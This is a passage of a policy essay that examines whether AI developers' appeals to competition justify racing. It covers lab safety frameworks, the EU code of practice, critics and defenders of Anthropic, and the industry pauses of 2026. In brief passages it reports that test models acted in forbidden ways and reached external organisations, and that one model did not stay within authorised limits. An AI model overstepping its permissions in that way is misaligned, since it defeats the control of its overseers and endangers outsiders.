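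Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry and its plans for itself differ most where the danger is greatest. One threshold covers AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that has doubled the pace of AI progress. At that point, Anthropic recommends that a developer have a strong argument that nobody, not even a team backed by a leading state or the company's own chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. For itself, Anthropic promises only to do as much of this as it can. Its plan includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and reports that an outside expert reviews. These precautions are substantial, but they do not include a promise to hold the model back until somebody can make the argument.

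### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic has promised restraint under certain conditions. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) sets out these promises in an appendix on competitors, and version 3.4 keeps that appendix. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that cross the threshold for automating research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that *all* the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. If one competitor has found a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a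 significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

The first promise is what one would want from a leader, but it lapses when a rival catches up, even though Anthropic's own model has become no safer. The second promise is then supposed to take over, but a single careless company can prevent that. If Anthropic had five competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of giving it strong evidence of their safety, all five would do so only about a third of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic would have made no promise to delay.

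Uncertainty also favours going ahead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A duty to wait that requires clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence about every rival, will rarely apply. People who impose a grave risk normally have to show that it is acceptable, but here the developer may go ahead unless the evidence shows that it can wait without losing too much.

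Anthropic can still do more than it promised. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and the appendix adds that it would strongly consider one. But outsiders can't rely on Anthropic to pause, or accuse it of breaking a promise if it doesn't.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

When OpenAI announced a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

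This is a claim about marginal risk, and it makes better sense for some dangers than for others. If a rival's chatbot already gives anyone who asks good instructions for making a nerve agent, a poisoner gains little from a second chatbot, so OpenAI's strict filter on the same question protects hardly anybody. The danger that developers lose control of a system is different. A rival's model might escape and OpenAI's might too, and the second accident would add to the first. The clause's reasoning therefore holds only for dangers that one careless company can create in full by itself.

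OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's reasoning in one respect, because they apply only after a rival has acted. The condition that OpenAI stay more careful than the rival protects less than it may appear to. If every developer promises only to be somewhat better than the worst, the worst sets the standard for them all. Each can also truthfully report that its own adjustment made little difference, just as an eighteenth plant adds less danger than the first.

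Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, which would protect society only if all the relevant organisations applied them, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others "across the field adopt similar protocols". This comes close to Baier's view that nobody has a reason to make a useless sacrifice. The argument holds in part for protection against theft, because securing one laboratory's model does little good if a thief can take an equally capable model from another. It does not hold for safeguards that keep DeepMind's own systems under control, since those work whatever other developers do.

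Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit that they "will only proceed" with a model if the systemic risks stemming from it are acceptable. On its face, this commitment doesn't rely on competitive necessity, because it concerns the signatory's own model, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make that model less dangerous. A company might still consider competition when deciding what is acceptable, because signatories write their own criteria.

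Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed, accepting in Europe a test that they would not promise to meet alone elsewhere. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a powerful model on the European market, so a signatory has less reason to fear that competitors will take advantage of its restraint.

### The case for a careful company at the frontier

The best defence of a company like Anthropic is independent of these clauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they thought the size of the risk depended on how developers built AI. A careful company could publish safety methods for others to use, attract talented people by behaving well, and tell the public enough to make regulation better. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

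Amodei gives an example of how Anthropic tries to influence other AI companies. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

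An invented example shows how much a careful company would have to influence its competitors to offset the risk it adds. Suppose two careless companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a global disaster, for a total risk of 19%. A careful third company with a 3% risk raises the total to about 21.4% if it changes nothing else. It would have to lower each competitor's risk from 10% to about 8.6% to leave the world no worse off. With five careless companies, it would have to lower each one's risk only to about 9.5%, since a safety method does more good when more companies adopt it. Reductions of this size may be achievable, but if the extra competition first made the two careless companies hurry, raising each one's risk to 11%, the total would be about 23.2%, and the careful company would have to offset that increase as well.

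There is some evidence that Anthropic's example influences other developers. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic like that of its employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered the same day that this was a great idea and that "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). However, Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that the bargain is a good one, because Anthropic's products encourage others to race towards superintelligence even as its example encourages them to race towards safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate.

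A company at the frontier may also influence the law, for better or worse. In 2024 Anthropic persuaded California's legislators to remove a proposed Frontier Model Division, a state body with expertise in advanced AI, from a safety bill, arguing that its mandate was vague. William Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher, thought Anthropic should have helped to improve the body or design a better one. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. He also wants individual states to be free to go further. He now supports rules that would also bind his competitors, as anyone who cites competition to justify imposing risk should.

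The argument that Anthropic displaces worse companies is harder to assess. Several AI developers can operate at once, and OpenAI stayed in business after Anthropic was founded. But some of what developers need is scarce. If Anthropic shut down, its rivals would hire many of its researchers and rent its computers, so its presence keeps some resources out of their hands. Wisor's worse-actor argument would apply to those resources but not to the rest of what Anthropic does.

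Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first reason is about competition. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if everyone joined it. If he would, Anthropic is continuing because of competition, and a good enough agreement could change that. If he wouldn't, the case for continuing depends on the benefits and on his confidence about safety, and he has to persuade the people at risk that both are sufficient. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei is confident or how Anthropic would notice that it was wrong.

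### Saunders's rules for a race

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on making advanced systems safe. He began to think about principles while the company was discussing the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The draft did not commit OpenAI to withholding systems at "Critical", the highest level of risk. When people objected, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release such a system if OpenAI thought it was the right thing to do. OpenAI then promised not to release systems at the two highest levels unless it could reduce the risk, but Saunders kept thinking about the executive's question.

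He prefers principles to case-by-case calculation because the people doing the calculating may be biased, misinformed or manipulated. His principles for a race require a developer to

- have a strategy for getting out of it,
- keep accurate intelligence about the other racers,
- work out how bad it would be if an opponent won, and weigh that against the dangers of racing, and
- seriously attempt alternatives.

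A developer should seek the broadest legitimate authority it can for its decisions and should not give power to people nobody can hold to account.

A careful company could accept all of these principles and still build advanced AI, but they would change what it has to show. For example, Anthropic's promises about its lead are only as reliable as its knowledge of its rivals' progress, which by its own account will often be poor. General Groves faced the same problem in 1944 and resolved it by assuming the worst about Germany.

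Saunders found little sign of the principles about racing at OpenAI. He gave the company some credit for a clause in its 2018 charter, though he thought it mostly unrealistic. The clause says that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. This is almost the reverse of a competitive necessity claim, because a better rival is a reason to stop. The clause has rarely constrained anyone, perhaps because few developers consider their competitors more careful than themselves.

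Saunders's rule that nobody should impose significant risks without overwhelming evidence of net benefit drew more criticism. He had suggested that benefits only 1.1 times the costs would not be enough but that ten times might be. One reader objected that a tenfold margin would cripple even honest and responsible developers. Another proposed looking instead at how many people without a financial interest had examined the decision, and whether they agreed. Saunders gave up the number, at least for the risk of extinction, and said he wanted something like 95% confidence that the act would do more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias. This is a better rule, since a small advantage on paper can come entirely from wishful thinking. It is still demanding, because few people outside the companies, and not everyone inside them, would claim 95% confidence about the effects of racing to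 build AGI.

### Whether racing resembles murder

Two people on an internet forum, who both feared that AI could kill everyone, disagreed about whether Anthropic's strategy could be right at all. One argued that building a doomsday machine is wrong in the way that murder is wrong, and that other people's plans to build one are no excuse. By this reasoning, if several people are planning to murder Bob, it would still be wrong to murder him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to succeed.

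The defender replied that the cases differ because Bob ordinarily lives if you don't murder him, whereas if one company stops, someone else may build the system and everyone may die anyway. They gave the example of a surgeon, who may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. They agreed that pushing ahead would be highly reckless if only one company could cause the disaster and could prevent it by stopping, but said that no company was in that position. They also agreed that Anthropic probably speeds up development, and that this is bad, but wanted to weigh it against the good the company does.

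The critic replied to the surgeon example that a doctor may not operate on people without asking them. Thomson would agree if the patient can answer, but that doesn't settle what to do about eight billion people who will never agree.

A better example for the defender was a country with two large parties, both eager for genocide. It seems acceptable to start a third party that draws on the same voters but has wiser leaders, but the critic disagreed and compared Anthropic to such a party. The example favours the defender more than AI does, because each voter has only one vote, so the third party weakens the other two as it grows. A third AI company takes some customers and researchers from the others, but it also attracts new money, trains new researchers and shows everybody what is possible.

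The comparison with murder is decisive against a company that says only that somebody else would do it. It is less useful against a company that says it is reducing the danger, because Bob's murderer does nothing to protect him. Separately, the critic argued that nobody knows AGI will arrive in the next ten or twenty years whatever anyone does, and that people who treat its arrival as certain have excused themselves in advance for helping to bring it about. The critic also argued that if a company worth billions closed because it feared causing human extinction, governments and other companies' employees would take the danger far more seriously. The defender doubted that other developers would change course. Neither had evidence, since no such company has ever closed for this reason.

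### The pauses of 2026

Companies did slow down in 2026, however, which is some evidence that they could. Outsiders were already bearing risk by then. Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test acted in unplanned or forbidden ways, and some of these models reached external organisations, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

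OpenAI was the first to slow down. On 18 August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 11 September, Altman told employees that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

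"Pacing the frontier" became the slogan for such proposals. A group of employees used it as the title of a letter, and Amodei (2026) used a version of it as the title of his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast was reckless. He concluded, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Of the three steps he proposed, Anthropic took only the first, admitting evaluators, on its own. The other two, common limits among companies in democratic countries and coordination with China, need others to agree.

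Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. ETV Bharat reported that on 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He seemed to offer the delay as proof that a company could hold back a model on its own when it saw a reason to, and he did not argue that competition left Meta no choice.

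Later in September, after further incidents, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

Anthropic followed on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the first stage of training its next one from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" but said that no safety incident had prompted the postponement. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed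 adjustable limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, they argued that common standards are essential to keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage, but did not propose anyone to enforce them.

### What a short pause can prove

Taken literally, "we have no choice" is false. The two companies that competitors most often cite as a reason to hurry both stopped important work, and neither was ruined. Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before it announced its delay, and investors still valued it at about $1.3 trillion. A company in that position can't easily say that a six-week pause would destroy it. The self-protection claim therefore fails for pauses of this length, and anyone who relies on it in future will have to say how long a pause would be ruinous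 and why.

Anthropic's postponement is better evidence than OpenAI's pause because nothing had forced it. OpenAI stopped after its systems had got out of hand, when continuing might have brought lawsuits and new laws, so it may only have been protecting itself. Anthropic's postponement also shows that the company was willing to do alone, for a while, the kind of thing its policy declines to promise. This is consistent with the policy, since declining to promise something doesn't rule out doing it.

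It is much harder to draw conclusions about longer restraint. A six-week delay slightly reduces a company's lead, and the company may recover some of it afterwards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to offset part of the delay. After a year, customers might have moved to another company's models, and researchers might have left for laboratories where they could train new ones. The fiftieth week of a delay may set a company back far more than the fifth. No AI company has yet tried anything comparable to the slow chemical plant's extra year.

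The pauses also do not show what happens when one company holds back and its closest rival does not. It was unclear whether OpenAI's pause had ended when Anthropic announced its own, so Anthropic may have slowed down while OpenAI was still paused. That would be encouraging evidence for conditional restraint, but would reveal little about unilateral restraint and nothing about how Chinese companies would respond to either.

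Six weeks may also be too short to make anyone safer. Anthropic is using the time to move dozens of engineers, and later more than 100 other employees, to safety and security work, and to train sensitive models on isolated computers. The benefit could outlast the delay if those people stay in their new roles. If they return to their old work in January and the company hurries to catch up, outsiders will have gained very little.

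January should provide a better test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress, and the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its rivals may have released something better by then. If Anthropic still waits, it will have shown that a company can put safety before its competitive position. If it resumes before it is satisfied, it will have to explain which rival led it to do so and how resuming protects anyone else.
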